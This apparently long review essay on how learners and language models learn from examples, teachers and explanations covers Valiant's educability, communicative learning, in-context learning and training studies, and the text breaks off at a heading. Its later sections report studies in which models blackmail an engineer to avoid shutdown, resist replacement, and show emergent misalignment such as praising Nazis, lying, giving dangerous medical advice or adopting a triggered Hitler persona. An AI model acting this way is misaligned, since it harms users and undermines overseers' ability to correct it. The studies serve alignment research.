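Thinking is computation on data the learner already holds. A sudoku and its solution contain the same information for a solver with unlimited computing power, because the puzzle determines the solution. A person may still need half an hour to work it out, and then knows something they didn't know before. Similarly, a teaching set has enough examples to determine the answer, but a real learner may need much longer to find it. Valiant's limit on the number of computational steps already partly allowed for this.

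*From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a measure of what a learner with limited computing power can get from data. One of its cases is AlphaZero, a program that became superhuman at board games by playing against itself. AlphaZero used no human games and started with only the rules and a learning algorithm, both short to write down. By classical measures it learned almost nothing, even though training produced a large network that encodes a lot of strategy.

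Epiplexity is the amount of information in the model that gives the shortest total description of the data within a fixed computing budget. The rest of the description is whatever looks random to a learner with that budget. A rough way to estimate epiplexity is to plot a model's loss during training and take the area between the curve and its final level. The loss never falls on random digits, so the area is zero. It falls almost at once on a text that repeats one word, so the area is small. It keeps falling for a long time on rich material, so the area is large. The same data can have different epiplexity for different learners. For example, the output of a good random-number generator is pure noise to anyone without the key that produced it, but completely predictable to someone who has the key and can run the program.

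Epiplexity therefore lets a theory based on loss describe learning from computation, as long as the theory counts computing time as well as examples. Epiplexity measures how much structure a learner extracts, but not whether that structure is useful for a particular task. It also fits deduction better than analogy. The gears and the sudoku only require working out what follows from what the learner already knows, while the analogy also assumes that electricity behaves like water. If that assumption is wrong, more thinking will take the student further from the truth.

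## Can one model cover examples, instruction and reasoning?

Most of the learners described so far do one thing: they generalise from examples, interpret a teacher's choices or take in comments. People do all of these and then reason with what they have learned. Two proposals try to cover the whole range. Leslie Valiant asks what a learner needs in order to be educated. Luyao Yuan and Song-Chun Zhu treat all learning as communication between minds. (Song-Chun Zhu is not the Zhu whose work on machine teaching came up earlier.)

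### Educability

Valiant (2024), in *The Parameters of Educability*, defines educability as a combination of three abilities, each with its own mathematical basis:

1. Learning from examples. The basis is his own theory of probably approximately correct learning.
2. Taking in explicit instructions, such as a rule or a recipe, and applying them later. The basis is Alan Turing's 1936 proof that a single machine can carry out any procedure that someone gives it as a list of steps.
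3. Chaining together what the learner acquired in these two ways, perhaps years apart, and applying the result to a new situation. The basis is Robust Logic, a system Valiant published in 2000.

The learner chains rules in what Valiant calls the Mind's Eye, a working memory that holds a few objects, their properties and their relationships. Each rule the learner applies adds to the contents of this memory. Valiant claims that humans, unlike other species, can build advanced civilisations because they have all three abilities, and that no two of them would be enough.

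Suppose a babysitter is looking after a boy at a party, and somebody offers him a slice of cake with a pale green filling. Her Mind's Eye holds the boy, the cake and the filling, and the facts that the filling is in the cake and the cake is for the boy. She has learned to recognise pistachio cream from years of eating desserts, so she adds "contains nuts" to the filling and then to the cake. His parents have told her that he is allergic to nuts, and that if anyone offers him something containing them, she should take it away and ring his parents. That instruction now applies, so she follows it.

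She has never seen a child react to pistachio cake, so she could not have learned from examples to stop the boy from eating it. His parents never mentioned this cake, so their instruction wasn't enough either. If she couldn't combine what she knew about the filling with what she knew about his allergy, she would still let him eat it.

### How reliable is a chain of rules?

If the babysitter misjudges 4% of fillings and the parents' instruction is wrong in 1% of cases, her conclusion is wrong in at most 5%, because in the worst case the two kinds of mistake never coincide and their rates add up. *Enhanced and Efficient Reasoning in Large Learning Models* (Valiant, 2026) gives the example of rules that are each 90% accurate, for which a chained conclusion might have a guaranteed accuracy of 80%. Valiant calls chaining sound when it has such a guarantee.

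His main example is a story in which Bob insults Joe, Sue likes Joe, and Sue takes revenge on Bob. From many such stories, a system might learn that z takes revenge on x when x has wronged someone z likes, or when one of several other conditions holds. The system learns from both positive and negative examples, so the rule has to be approximately right both about when revenge occurs and about when it doesn't.

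The guarantee requires very accurate rules because its proof, which Cheng (2018) reproduces in *AI Reasoning Systems*, allows for every rule going wrong on every combination of objects in the scene. With seven objects and five rules about pairs of objects, there are 5 × 7² = 245 possible mistakes. To keep the total error below 5%, the system has to learn each rule to an error of about 0.02%. With 1,000 objects, the limit for each rule would be one error in 100 million. A small working memory therefore makes the required accuracy much easier to reach.

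Learning many rules is less of a problem, because the system can use the same examples for all of them. By the formula for finite classes, learning one conjunction over ten attributes takes about 1,400 examples for 1% error and 95% confidence. Learning 1,000 such conjunctions takes about 2,100, if each example shows, for each conjunction, whether it holds.

The guarantee also assumes that the rules are as accurate during reasoning as they were in training. The babysitter's 4% error rate may come from ice cream and pastries, so it may not hold for a cake with green food colouring. Later steps in a chain also work on scenes that earlier steps have altered, and these may not resemble the scenes the system learned from.

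In 2008, Loizos Michael and Valiant tested chaining on the task of predicting missing words, using about 500,000 sentences of news text. Before learning to predict a given word, the system used rules it had already learned to add likely but unstated facts to each scene. According to Cheng's review, this raised average accuracy from 66.2% to 74.5% when the scenes recorded only which verbs linked which words. Chaining helped much less when the scenes also recorded which words were close together, raising accuracy from 78.7% to 80.2%.

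Another computer scientist, Brendan Juba, objects to keeping the rules explicit. He proved that a system can sometimes answer a question from partial examples without writing down the rules they support, and *Implicitly Learning to Reason in First Order Logic* extends this idea to a richer logical language. One of Valiant's replies is that explicit rules let people add their own. This is a strong reason for using them in teaching, because the parents' instruction can go straight into the babysitter's set of rules, whereas a system that stores only examples needs some other way to take it in.

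### Whom to believe

A system that can learn from true instructions can also learn from false ones. Valiant calls a learner's policy for deciding which information to accept "belief choice". The policy can depend on the information's source or on how well it fits what the learner already believes. Checking the information against the world is a separate task, which he calls "belief verification". A learner can compare a new belief with remembered cases, combine it with other beliefs to look for contradictions, or do an experiment. But a physics student can't repeat every experiment behind quantum mechanics, and nobody can observe events from centuries ago.

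Valiant cites evidence on children from a 2012 book by the psychologist Paul Harris. In one experiment, two adults give different names to an object the child has never seen. Up to the age of three, children believe the more familiar adult, even if they have heard that person name things wrongly. By five, they prefer a relative stranger who has been more accurate. Between two strangers with similar records, they tend to believe the one who is culturally closer to them, for example in accent.

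The five-year-olds' choice is easy to justify with Bayes' rule. Suppose the familiar adult is right 60% of the time and the stranger 90%, their mistakes are independent, and exactly one of them is right about this object. The probability that it is the stranger is

(0.9 × 0.4) / (0.9 × 0.4 + 0.1 × 0.6) = 0.86

The three-year-olds' policy may still be sensible in ordinary life, where a child rarely knows a stranger's track record and a parent is more likely to mean well. Valiant concludes from the variety of human policies that none is best in every environment. He therefore treats belief choice as a parameter that the designer of an educable machine has to set, like the size of a computer's memory.

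He adds that most AI systems don't yet face this decision because people select their training data. A model that reads web pages and messages while it works is more likely to face it, since some of that text may contain false information or instructions from strangers.

In a review that shares the title of Valiant's 2024 book, *The Importance of Being Educable*, Cummins argues that the three abilities fit practical problem-solving better than philosophy, theology or politics. A student can learn the theory in Plato's *Republic* from a good instructor, but it is unclear what applying it would mean, and no experiment would show whether the student's own ideal society was right. Chaining seems possible, since the student could work out what Plato would have thought of a modern parliament, but the student would have no way to verify the conclusion. Valiant acknowledges this weakness, and Cummins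 thinks the book is in the end a warning about human gullibility rather than a new theory of human uniqueness.

### Do AI systems have only the first ability?

In December 2024, Valiant wrote that present AI systems "in essence" have only the first ability, learning from examples. That is still a fair description of the first stage of training a language model, but it no longer describes what models can do. Current models can learn from instruction, as when a user explains the rules of an invented card game and then plays it with the model. The proof about sample compression that AI agents found and Cai and colleagues published uses a far longer chain of reasoning than any of Valiant's examples.

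By May 2026, Valiant had changed his criticism. He observes that most language models can now answer whether Aristotle owned a coffee machine, although nobody trained them on what Greek philosophers kept in their kitchens. He presumes that they do it by chaining separate pieces of knowledge. He also counts chain-of-thought, in which a model generates intermediate steps, as chaining. He now objects that there is no known proof that these chains are sound.

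This narrower criticism is more convincing. The certainty of the Riemann proof came from Lean and other checkers, and the best models in *Humanity's First Exam* were less reliable over repeated tries than on a single one. But Robust Logic would not give a useful guarantee for a long proof either. If each step is 99.9% reliable, adding up the possible errors leaves no guarantee after 1,000 steps.

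People can also retain instructions for longer than models usually do. A model loses the rules of the card game when the conversation ends, unless software saves them or a developer trains the model on them. The New Yorker's *What Does It Really Mean to Learn* emphasises that people may keep a piece of knowledge for decades before finding a use for it.

Valiant proposes adding labels to language models' text to make their reasoning sounder. In the revenge story, "Bob" would get a label meaning "insulted someone" and "Joe" one meaning "was insulted". He proves that these labels put rules such as the one about revenge in a class that a machine can learn efficiently. The proof covers only scenes in which no relationship occurs twice. If Joan also likes Bill, the labels show that Sue and Joan each like someone and that Joe and Bill are each liked, but not who likes whom. The rule would wrongly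 predict that Joan will take revenge too. Valiant expects a trained network to avoid such mistakes on real text, but nobody has tested the proposal.

### Six minds

Yuan and Zhu (2023), in *Communicative Learning*, base their model on what a teacher and pupil know about each other. It has six "minds", one of which is the state of the world. The table shows what each might contain when a pupil has learned "greater than" instead of "greater than or equal to".

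| Mind | Content |
|---|---|
| The world | The right answer for 7 and 7 is "yes" |
| The teacher | The rule is "greater than or equal to" |
| The student | The rule is "greater than" |
| The teacher's picture of the student | The student has learned the rule |
| The student's picture of the teacher | The teacher means "greater than" |
| Common ground | Both know the answer when the numbers differ, and each knows that the other does |

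The teacher and student also have goals and ways of acting, and each has an idea of the other's. Messages between them should bring the six minds closer together. In principle, the student could consider what the teacher thinks the student thinks, and so on without end, but Yuan and Zhu stop at a student who knows the teacher is adapting to them.

They obtain other kinds of learning by leaving out parts of the model. In their example, a student must work out which of four sets the teacher has in mind: {4, 5}, {4, 5, 6}, {1, 2, 3} or {1, 2, 4, 6}. Each message is one number from that set. Suppose the teacher has {4, 5} in mind and the student starts out thinking all four sets are equally likely.

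| Kind of learning | Source of the data | Student | Belief in {4, 5} after one number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passive (level 0) | Random members of the set | Assumes random choice | 46% after a 4, 60% after a 5 |
| Active (level 0) | Answers to questions | Chooses the questions | 50% after asking about 5 |
| Taught (level 1) | A helpful teacher | Assumes random choice | 60% after a 5 |
| Taught and aware of it (level 2) | A helpful teacher | Expects help | 100% |

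The passive student needs about eight numbers to reach 95%, because the only evidence against {4, 5, 6} is that no 6 has turned up. The active student can finish by asking a second question, about 6. The aware student reasons as in recursive teaching. A teacher would send 3 for {1, 2, 3}, so 1 and 2 can mean {1, 2, 4, 6}. That leaves 6 to mean {4, 5, 6}, so a 4 or a 5 must mean {4, 5}.

Teacher and student don't need to agree on this code beforehand. In *Communicative Learning*, a doctoral thesis on the same theory, Yuan (2022) trained pairs of neural networks on games of this kind, holding one network fixed while the other learned, then switching. The teacher first learned to use any message that fitted only the target. The student then learned to rule out any object that had such a message if the teacher didn't send it. The pair went on to learn harder cases in roughly the order that recursive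 teaching predicts.

### Teaching robots what matters

The most realistic test was a game in which a person commanded three simulated robot scouts looking for a safe path across a 20-by-20-tile map. The scouts could pursue four goals: saving time, investigating suspicious devices, exploring, and collecting resources. Only the person knew how much each goal mattered, but they relied on the scouts to explore the map. In each round the scouts proposed three moves, and the person accepted or rejected each one.

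The scouts learned from these answers in two ways. If the person accepted a detour to a suspicious device, the scouts gave more weight to investigating devices. They also drew inferences from the person's choice of this combination of answers over the seven other possible ones, assuming that a helpful person would choose the combination that taught them most.

Yuan analysed the results of 135 students in three groups of 45. The scouts gave one group no explanation of their proposals, another a one-sentence explanation, and the third a full account of costs and benefits. Kendall's τ measured how closely the scouts' ranking of the four goals matched the true ranking. It is 1 if two rankings agree completely, −1 if one is the reverse of the other and about 0 if they are unrelated. It was 0.2 without explanations, 0.4 with short ones and 0.5 with full ones. Four goals form six pairs, so, ignoring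 ties, the scouts ordered an average of 3.6, 4.2 and 4.5 pairs correctly, compared with 3 by chance.

Explanations clearly helped people teach the scouts. But the scouts used the same learning method in all three groups, so the experiment can't show whether reasoning about why the person chose those answers helped them learn. Testing this would require a comparison with scouts who took the answers literally. Yuan excluded 13 people because their scores were outliers, which makes the results somewhat less reliable.

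One finding doesn't fit the theory neatly. People who received full explanations understood the scouts' current priorities better than people who received short ones, but the scouts did not learn significantly more from them. If understanding a student better improves teaching, the scouts should have learned more. Yuan suggests that people may have had too much to think about, or that accepting or rejecting three proposals gave them too little room to use what they knew.

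### "Beyond Shannon's limit"

In 1948, Claude Shannon proved that every communication channel has a capacity, a maximum rate at which it can carry information reliably. Yuan and Zhu say that their method exceeds this limit. They argue that when Alice sends Bob a description of what she sees, Bob can rule out any case that a shorter description would fit, because she could have sent the shorter one instead.

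Suppose there are 64 possible pictures, Alice's description fits 16 of them, and the shorter description fits 8 of those 16. If Bob takes her literally, he gains log₂(64/16) = 2 bits. If he also considers that she didn't send the shorter description, he rules out the 8 pictures it fits and gains log₂(64/8) = 3 bits. Yuan states as a proposition that the second gain is larger, which is true whenever some pictures fit both descriptions.

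This is consistent with Shannon's theorem, which lets the sender and receiver agree on any codebook. Alice and Bob could have agreed in advance that the long description would stand for those 8 pictures, and Bob would then have gained 3 bits without thinking about Alice's mind. In the game with four sets, identifying the target takes 2 bits. A choice among six numbers can carry up to log₂ 6 ≈ 2.58 bits, so the aware student stays within the limit. With seven equally likely sets, even a student who understood the teacher perfectly couldn't always identify the target from one of six numbers.

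Yuan and Zhu have shown that reasoning about a partner can make better use of a channel than literal interpretation does. This reasoning can replace an explicit agreement only if both sides reason the same way. If Alice hadn't thought of the shorter description, and all 16 pictures were equally likely, Bob would rule out the correct picture half the time.

### When should a lesson stop?

Yuan and Zhu also ask when a teacher and student should stop, which they call the halting problem of learning, and they list possible answers. The name comes from Turing's halting problem. Turing proved that no single procedure can determine, for every program, whether it will ever finish. Yuan and Zhu don't prove a similar result about learning.

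Ideally, they stop when all six minds agree. In practice, a teacher may stop because the student seems to have understood, or because further progress looks unlikely. A student may stop because there seems to be nothing more to learn. Both can be wrong, as with the pupil who has learned "greater than". After a hundred correct answers on random pairs, the teacher believes the student has learned the teacher's rule, and the student believes the teacher is using the student's rule. Both have a reason to stop, although their rules differ. Only a test on a pair of equal numbers, such as 7 and 7, would reveal the mistake. The list of stopping conditions separates actual agreement from apparent agreement, which measuring only the student's errors on random cases would not do.

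### Predictions and proofs

Valiant's theorems are stronger than those for communicative learning. *Robust logics* (2000) proves that learning rules and reasoning with them both take a feasible amount of computation and have bounded errors. These results cover learning from examples and chaining rules, but no theorem establishes how well a whole educable system performs if some of its instructions are false. The main guarantee in communicative learning applies only to the teacher-aware gradient learner described earlier, and only under conditions on how the teacher chooses examples.

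Both proposals make vaguer predictions because they cover so much. Yuan and Zhu let the designer choose how each participant values messages and updates beliefs, or let the participants learn this from experience. That freedom helps explain why so many earlier methods are special cases, and it means that researchers can always blame a failed experiment on the chosen functions rather than the theory. The substantive prediction is that students who expect help will learn faster from a helpful teacher than students who don't. Researchers had already tested this in narrower models, with mixed results when the teachers were people.

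Educability has even more parameters, including whom to trust, which methods of reasoning to teach, how to manage the Mind's Eye and how to form new concepts. Valiant considers this true to human thought and infers that no single score, such as an IQ, can measure a mind. But the definition fits both a child who believes everybody and one who believes only their parents. His boldest claim is that the combination of abilities is unique to humans. The physicist Sean Carroll, who interviewed him about it, calls this an untested conjecture. Valiant leaves open whether psychologists can devise a meaningful test of educability. One possibility would be to train people to recognise unfamiliar objects, give them a verbal rule about those objects several weeks later, and see whether they combine the two without a prompt.

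The two theories also leave out different things. Yuan and Zhu assume that teacher and student are cooperative and honest, so their student never has to decide whether to believe the teacher. Valiant's learner does have to decide, but then treats an instruction as a program to carry out, without inferring what the teacher meant. The babysitter has to judge whether to trust the boy's older brother, who says a little pistachio is fine, and also infer that parents who said "no nuts" would not want him to have marzipan.

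## Can a system trained by minimising loss learn from a teacher?

Suppose a page on a mathematics forum shows a wrong solution, a reply that points out the mistake, and then a corrected solution. A language model that ignored the reply would predict the corrected solution badly, so it has to use the correction to lower its loss on such pages. Training text also contains many worked examples, instructions and explanations, followed by words that depend on them. Defenders of the standard model can therefore argue that if a system predicts such text well enough, it will learn from teachers, although nobody designed it to.

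### From average loss to Bayesian inference

The mathematical version of this argument treats each document as a separate task. *An Information-Theoretic Analysis of In-Context Learning* (2024) uses a model of this kind and notes that its objective largely resembles the one language models minimise in their first stage of training. *Learning Universal Predictors* (2024) describes the training as three steps that the computer repeats:

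1. Pick a task at random, such as a concept that a teacher wants to convey.
2. Generate a sequence from that task, such as the teacher's examples followed by the name of the concept.
3. Adjust the weights to lower the logarithmic loss on each item, given the items before it.

Researchers call this meta-learning, or learning to learn, because the weights come to suit a whole range of tasks and not just one.

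To see what it produces, take one possible beginning of a sequence, c, and suppose that only two items ever follow it. The first follows 80% of the time. A model that gives the first item a probability of q has an average loss at this point of

−0.8 · ln q − 0.2 · ln(1 − q)

which is lowest when q is 0.8. A model that is free to respond differently to every beginning therefore does best by matching the true frequencies after each one. The frequency of an item x after c is

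P(x | c) = Σ P(τ | c) · P(x | c, τ)

where the sum runs over all the tasks τ. The term P(τ | c) is the posterior probability of the task, given what the sequence has shown so far. The best predictor therefore behaves as if it used Bayes' rule to infer the task and then averaged over the tasks that are still possible. Its prior for each task is that task's share of the training data.

The model's weights stay the same while it reads a new sequence. As *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning* (2025) explains, the model adapts only through its internal activity. This is one explanation of in-context learning, a language model's use of examples or instructions in its prompt. *In-Context Learning Is Provably Bayesian Inference* (2025) reaches the corresponding result for numerical predictions, where the best answer is the posterior mean. It calls how far a trained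 model falls short of that answer the "Bayes gap".

The argument also applies to a teacher's intentions. In the Dalmatian example, suppose half the training documents record an example chosen by a helpful teacher and half record one drawn at random, with an opening line identifying which. The best predictor then gives "Dalmatian" a probability of 4/5, like the pedagogical learner, or 2/3, like the literal learner, depending on the opening line. Without that line, it gives 8/11, or about 73%. Loss minimisation can thus produce either a literal or a pedagogical learner, depending on the information in the prompt about the source of the examples.

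### What the argument assumes

The result holds for lessons that come from the same distribution as the training documents. *Memory-Based Meta-Learning on Non-Stationary Distributions* (2023) acknowledges that networks trained this way lack the formal guarantees of many explicit Bayesian algorithms. It also suggests that the mechanisms behind in-context learning plausibly make models vulnerable to prompt injection, in which a stranger hides instructions in text the model reads.

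The network must also be able to represent the best predictor, and training must find it. *Learning Universal Predictors* shows that, with a finite amount of text, the exact minimiser of the empirical loss reproduces the frequencies of the training sequences. Its predictions would be useless for a lesson that wasn't among them. Any ability to handle new lessons must come from a prior preference, as it did with the rectangles on the board.

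Predicting what a pupil will say is also different from learning well from a teacher. If pupils in the training text repeat their mistake after 40% of corrections, a model that writes the pupil's part minimises its loss by repeating the mistake 40% of the time.

### Examples in the prompt

Experiments can show how close trained models come to the Bayesian ideal. In the number game, a person sees a few numbers from an unknown set between 1 and 100 and judges which other numbers belong to it. Bazigaran and Sohn (2025), in *Concept Generalization in Humans and Large Language Models*, gave 255 sets of examples to o1-mini, an OpenAI model from 2024. They compared its answers, and earlier answers from people, with a Bayesian model's predictions. People scored 0.36 and o1-mini scored 0.56 on a scale from 0 (identical to the Bayesian predictions) to 1 (maximally different).

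The gap was widest after a single example. People who saw only the number 10 thought that nearby numbers or other multiples of 5 might belong, while o1-mini mostly accepted 10 and little else. With four examples, o1-mini was about as close to the Bayesian model as people were.

The version of the Bayesian model that best fitted o1-mini's answers ignores the prior and maximises the likelihood. This version fitted people's answers worst. Maximising the likelihood would explain o1-mini's caution, because the example 10 is most likely if the set contains only 10. But the model's prior came from research on people, and o1-mini's training text may imply a different one. The result therefore shows that o1-mini did not generalise as people do, but it is weaker evidence about whether o1-mini approximates some other kind of Bayesian inference.

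*On Language Models' Sensitivity to Suspicious Coincidences* (Padmanabhan, Misra and colleagues, 2025) tested whether language models show the effect that Xu and Tenenbaum had found in word learning. The numbers 93, 43, 83 and 53 are all odd and all end in 3. Up to 100 there are 50 odd numbers but only 10 that end in 3, so a program that draws at random from the numbers that fit its rule is 5⁴, or 625, times as likely to produce these four if the rule is "ends in 3" as if it is "odd". People strongly prefer the narrower rule. Five language models, the strongest of them GPT-4o from 2024, showed no clear preference for it when given only the question, either with numbers or with sets of cities.

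The failure was not due to gaps in the models' knowledge of the individual numbers and cities. When the prompt listed the properties of each number, GPT-4o's answers matched people's almost perfectly. It could weigh the possible rules when given this list, but did not generate them without that help. Newer models usually reason at length before they answer, so they may generate such a list themselves.

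In these experiments a computer program produced the examples. Testing whether models infer more from a helpful teacher would require keeping the examples the same and changing only what the prompt says about who chose them, as Shafto and colleagues did with people. Two papers from 2026 describe similar tests. In *Flout at Your Own Risk*, a model builds something by following messages from several directors. One prompt tells it to take each message at face value, and another tells it to infer what it can and consider which director was most informative. The paper concludes that language models struggle to cooperate in this way when the participants know different things.

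*Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026) tests whether well-chosen examples help convey a criterion that the prompt already defines. No method of choosing or writing the examples did better than arbitrary examples with the same kind of label. When one method added examples to 105 of 236 definitions, the average information recovered about the criterion rose only from 0.046 to 0.048 bits. The prompts didn't say that a teacher had chosen the examples to help, so a model had no particular reason to infer anything from their selection. The definitions may also have left little for the examples to add.

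### Corrections in conversation

Klissarov, Cook and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Interactive In-Context Learning from Natural Language Feedback*, studied a setup closer to ordinary tutoring. A student model tried a hard problem in mathematics, programming or logic. If an automatic checker rejected the answer, a teacher model that could see the solution gave a hint, and the student tried again. The teacher gave away the solution in only about 0.3% of cases.

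Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5, two of the leading models of 2025, left many problems unsolved even after several hints. Smaller models generally did worse. In one conversation, Gemini 2.5 Flash based its answer on the false assumption that the solution to an equation shrinks towards zero. The teacher pointed to that assumption, but the model kept its answer. After the next hint, it gave the same answer again without any reasoning.

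The researchers then trained Flash on lessons of this kind in mathematics, giving it a reward of 1 whenever it reached the right answer before the lesson ended. For comparison, they trained another copy to answer problems in one attempt. The table shows the percentage of problems each version solved with a teacher's help in subjects the training had not covered.

| Subject | Original model | Trained on single attempts | Trained on lessons |
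|---|---|---|---|
| Abstract puzzles | 20.5 | 20.5 | 23.6 |
| Competitive programming | 33.3 | 32.8 | 37.0 |
| Linguistic puzzles | 42.0 | 42.4 | 56.0 |

Practice at solving problems alone hardly changed these scores, so using a hint seems to be a partly separate skill. The lessons also helped with tasks that had no teacher. Across ten of these, the average score rose from 46.9 to 51.7, with the largest gains in grouping related words and solving mazes. Code editing got slightly worse.

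The original models used corrections poorly even though they had been trained on an enormous amount of text, which counts against the simple form of the defence. But the remedy was to optimise the average result over many lessons, which broadly fits the meta-learning argument. Klissarov and colleagues also trained a model to predict the teacher's hints without seeing the solution. The model could then criticise its own attempts, and it did better with its own criticism than with hints from a teacher who knew the answer.

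Cook, Antognini and colleagues (2026) report in *Learning to Learn from Language Feedback with Social Meta-Learning* that training on lessons in mathematics also helps with programming, and vice versa. Their models also learned to ask for feedback, which language models rarely do even when a task is ambiguous.

A student that adapts more readily may also be easier to mislead. Klissarov and colleagues ask whether their training could encourage sycophancy, or agreeing with whatever a user says. The teacher always had the solution in training, so the student had little reason to learn when to doubt a hint.

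### After the conversation

A correction, like the rules of the invented card game, is normally lost when the conversation ends. According to Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn*, the main obstacle to training on every chat is that a network spreads its knowledge across all its weights, so adjusting them for something new can overwrite what they held before. Researchers first observed this "catastrophic forgetting" in tiny networks more than 35 years ago.

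Continual learning means adding new knowledge over time without losing the old. Dwarkesh Patel, who hosts a podcast about AI, called its absence a "huge huge problem" in June 2025 and did not expect a solution within a few years. Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, predicted a satisfying solution in 2026.

*Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026) builds on the observation that models often revise an answer well after a user objects to it. The method uses the model as its own teacher. It works out how the model would answer with the objection in its prompt, then trains the model to answer that way without the objection.

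The model still has to decide how far a correction applies. Suppose a user asks for a summary of a contract, gets two pages, and replies, "Too long, I'm on my phone." The model could learn to write shorter summaries for this user, for anyone on a phone, or for everybody. The reply fits all these rules, much as the two marked corners fitted 144 rectangles. *Different Feedback, Different Updates* (August 2026) focuses on this problem and treats it as an open research question. It points out that one reply may justify several changes that apply in different conditions, or may give no reliable reason for any lasting change.

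### The same answers for a different purpose

When developers do change the weights, the stated purpose of an example can affect what the model learns from it. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues trained language models on conversations in which a user asked for help with a program and the assistant supplied code with security flaws without warning the user. The trained models also praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations that had nothing to do with code. Betley and colleagues named this effect emergent misalignment.

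They then repeated the training with the same flawed code, but now the user asked for insecure code for a legitimate purpose, such as a class on computer security. These models did not show the broad misbehaviour. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) repeats the original team's proposed explanation that an assistant may give flawed code to a teacher without bad intentions, but that this is harder to believe of one who slips it to an unsuspecting user.

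Bayes' rule can show how much the request might matter. Suppose a learner starts with a probability of 1% that the assistant in the examples is malicious. A malicious assistant slips in flawed code half the time, and an honest one writes it by mistake 1% of the time. One flawed program raises the probability of malice to 34%, and a second raises it to 96%. If the user has asked for flawed code, both kinds of assistant will provide it, and the probability stays at 1%. The models changed as if something similar had happened, although gradient descent doesn't carry out this calculation explicitly.

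Dubiński and colleagues found that the classroom request did not completely remove the problem. They trained GPT-4.1 on the classroom examples and asked it general questions, such as what it really thought about women and men. It almost never gave misaligned answers to the plain questions, but when they added that the answer was for a class and for legitimate purposes only, 7.1% of its answers were misaligned. Models trained on secure code gave almost no misaligned answers in either case. GPT-4o, given the same classroom training, reached only 0.3%, so the effect depends on the model. In GPT-4.1, at least, the classroom request had confined the misbehaviour to prompts that resembled the training examples.

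### Inoculation prompting

Developers can also use a stated purpose to teach one habit from examples that contain two. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4.1 on answers to mathematics questions that were all in Spanish and all in capital letters. The model learned both habits. When the researchers put the instruction "You always speak in Spanish" in front of every training example and left it out during testing, the model replied in English but still often used capitals. With an instruction about capitals instead, it kept the Spanish and dropped the capitals.

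Tan and colleagues explain this by the size of the loss. If a model gives a Spanish answer a probability of 0.001, the loss is 6.9, and training changes the weights a lot to reduce it. If the instruction raises the probability to 0.95, the loss is only 0.05, and training changes the weights very little. The model doesn't need to learn to answer in Spanish in general, because the instruction already makes the Spanish answer likely.

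They tested the explanation by teaching a smaller model that "Bob" speaks Spanish and "Alice" writes in capitals. After that, "You are Bob" inoculated the model against Spanish, although the sentence doesn't mention a language. "You are Alice" inoculated it less strongly against capitals, and the researchers don't know why.

The method also worked on emergent misalignment. A model trained on examples of insecure code with "You are a malicious, evil assistant" in front of them still learned to write such code but rarely misbehaved elsewhere. Instructions that were worded like an effective one but didn't describe the bad behaviour didn't help. Early evidence suggests that inoculation also works against subliminal learning.

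*Inoculation Prompting* (2025), a separate paper with the same main title, sketches a theory of when a developer can suppress a bad habit while keeping a good one. Only part of what a model learns with the instruction carries over to prompts without it. If too little carries over, the good habit disappears too. Something like this may have happened with GPT-4.1, when the instruction about Spanish also weakened the habit of using capitals.

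A habit that inoculation suppresses can come back. Dubiński and colleagues inoculated GPT-4.1 against emergent misalignment and found that even "You are a direct, honest assistant" could bring out misaligned answers. They also trained the model on 90 answers that matched Hitler's biography, mixed with 3,000 harmless examples. Without inoculation, the model gave its name as Hitler 31% of the time when a question used the format of those 90 answers. When they put "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character" in front of the training examples, the trained model almost never called itself Hitler without an instruction, but it did so nearly every time that instruction was present.

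The source of the examples also mattered. In one experiment, GPT-4.1 learned from false answers to trivia questions, which were either its own, generated under the inoculating instruction, or another model's. When the instruction was given again, the version trained on its own answers gave misaligned answers about 12% of the time, compared with about 22% for the version trained on the other model's.

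### Reasons as well as examples

A teacher can also explain why an example is right. Anthropic explains its reasons in the constitution for its model Claude, a document describing how the model should behave, because it expects the explanations to make good values more likely to develop in training.

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) compared training examples with and without such reasons. In fictional situations where Claude Sonnet 4 could reach a goal by unethical means, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down, it did so in 22% of cases. Training on about 10,000 similar situations in which the assistant behaved well reduced this to 15%. The researchers then generated new answers using extra instructions that encouraged the assistant to discuss its values. Training on these answers, without the extra instructions, reduced the rate to about 3%.

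The assistant behaved well in both sets of examples, so good behaviour alone can't explain the difference. However, the extra instructions may have improved the answers in other ways. There is evidence that the explanation matters from a set of conversations in which users asked for advice about their own dilemmas. Training on 3 million tokens of this advice reduced misconduct to about 1%, as did training on about 85 million tokens of the more direct examples. When the researchers skipped the step in which Claude rewrote each answer to follow the constitution more closely, the rate was 19%.

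In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) ran a cleaner test, using identical examples. They first trained two copies of Llama 3.1-8B on different documents. One set explained a taste for certain cheeses by a preference for affordable things, and the other by a preference for American things. Both copies then trained on the same conversations, which contained preferences such as cream cheese over Brie. Afterwards, one favoured affordable art, transport and fashion, while the other took more pro-American positions on politics and culture. The conversations fitted both values, and the documents determined which one each model learned.

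They used the same method to teach models to accept being replaced. The rate of misconduct in the tests fell from 68% to 5% for Qwen2.5-32B and from 54% to 7% for Qwen3-32B. Training on good conversations that included written reasoning, but without the documents, lowered the rates only to 48% and 14%. With many more conversations, Qwen3-32B did about as well without the documents.

Li and colleagues also compared ways of expanding a short list of rules. Given only the rules, Qwen2.5-32B twisted them to justify harmful actions in 20% of cases. Adding detailed sub-rules reduced this to 12%, and adding the reasons for the rules reduced it to 2%.

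Training on text about good behaviour doesn't always have such effects. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (March 2026) trained one copy of a model about the size of o4-mini on 230,000 documents about AI systems that behave well, and another copy on the same number about systems that behave badly. After further training in reasoning, the two copies differed on questions that resembled the documents. In more realistic conversations they usually scored about the same, and when they acted as agents they were no different on average from a copy trained on neither set. On one test of concern for people's well-being, the copy trained on documents about bad behaviour did better.

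Differences in later training could explain why the studies conflict. Li and colleagues followed the explanations with conversations that put them into practice, while OpenAI followed its stories with mathematics, programming and reasoning questions and no safety training. Kutasov and colleagues found that the benefit of documents about the constitution survived further training, but this further training rewarded harmless behaviour. An explanation may not affect a model's behaviour much unless the model is also trained on examples that apply it.

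### Two readings of the evidence

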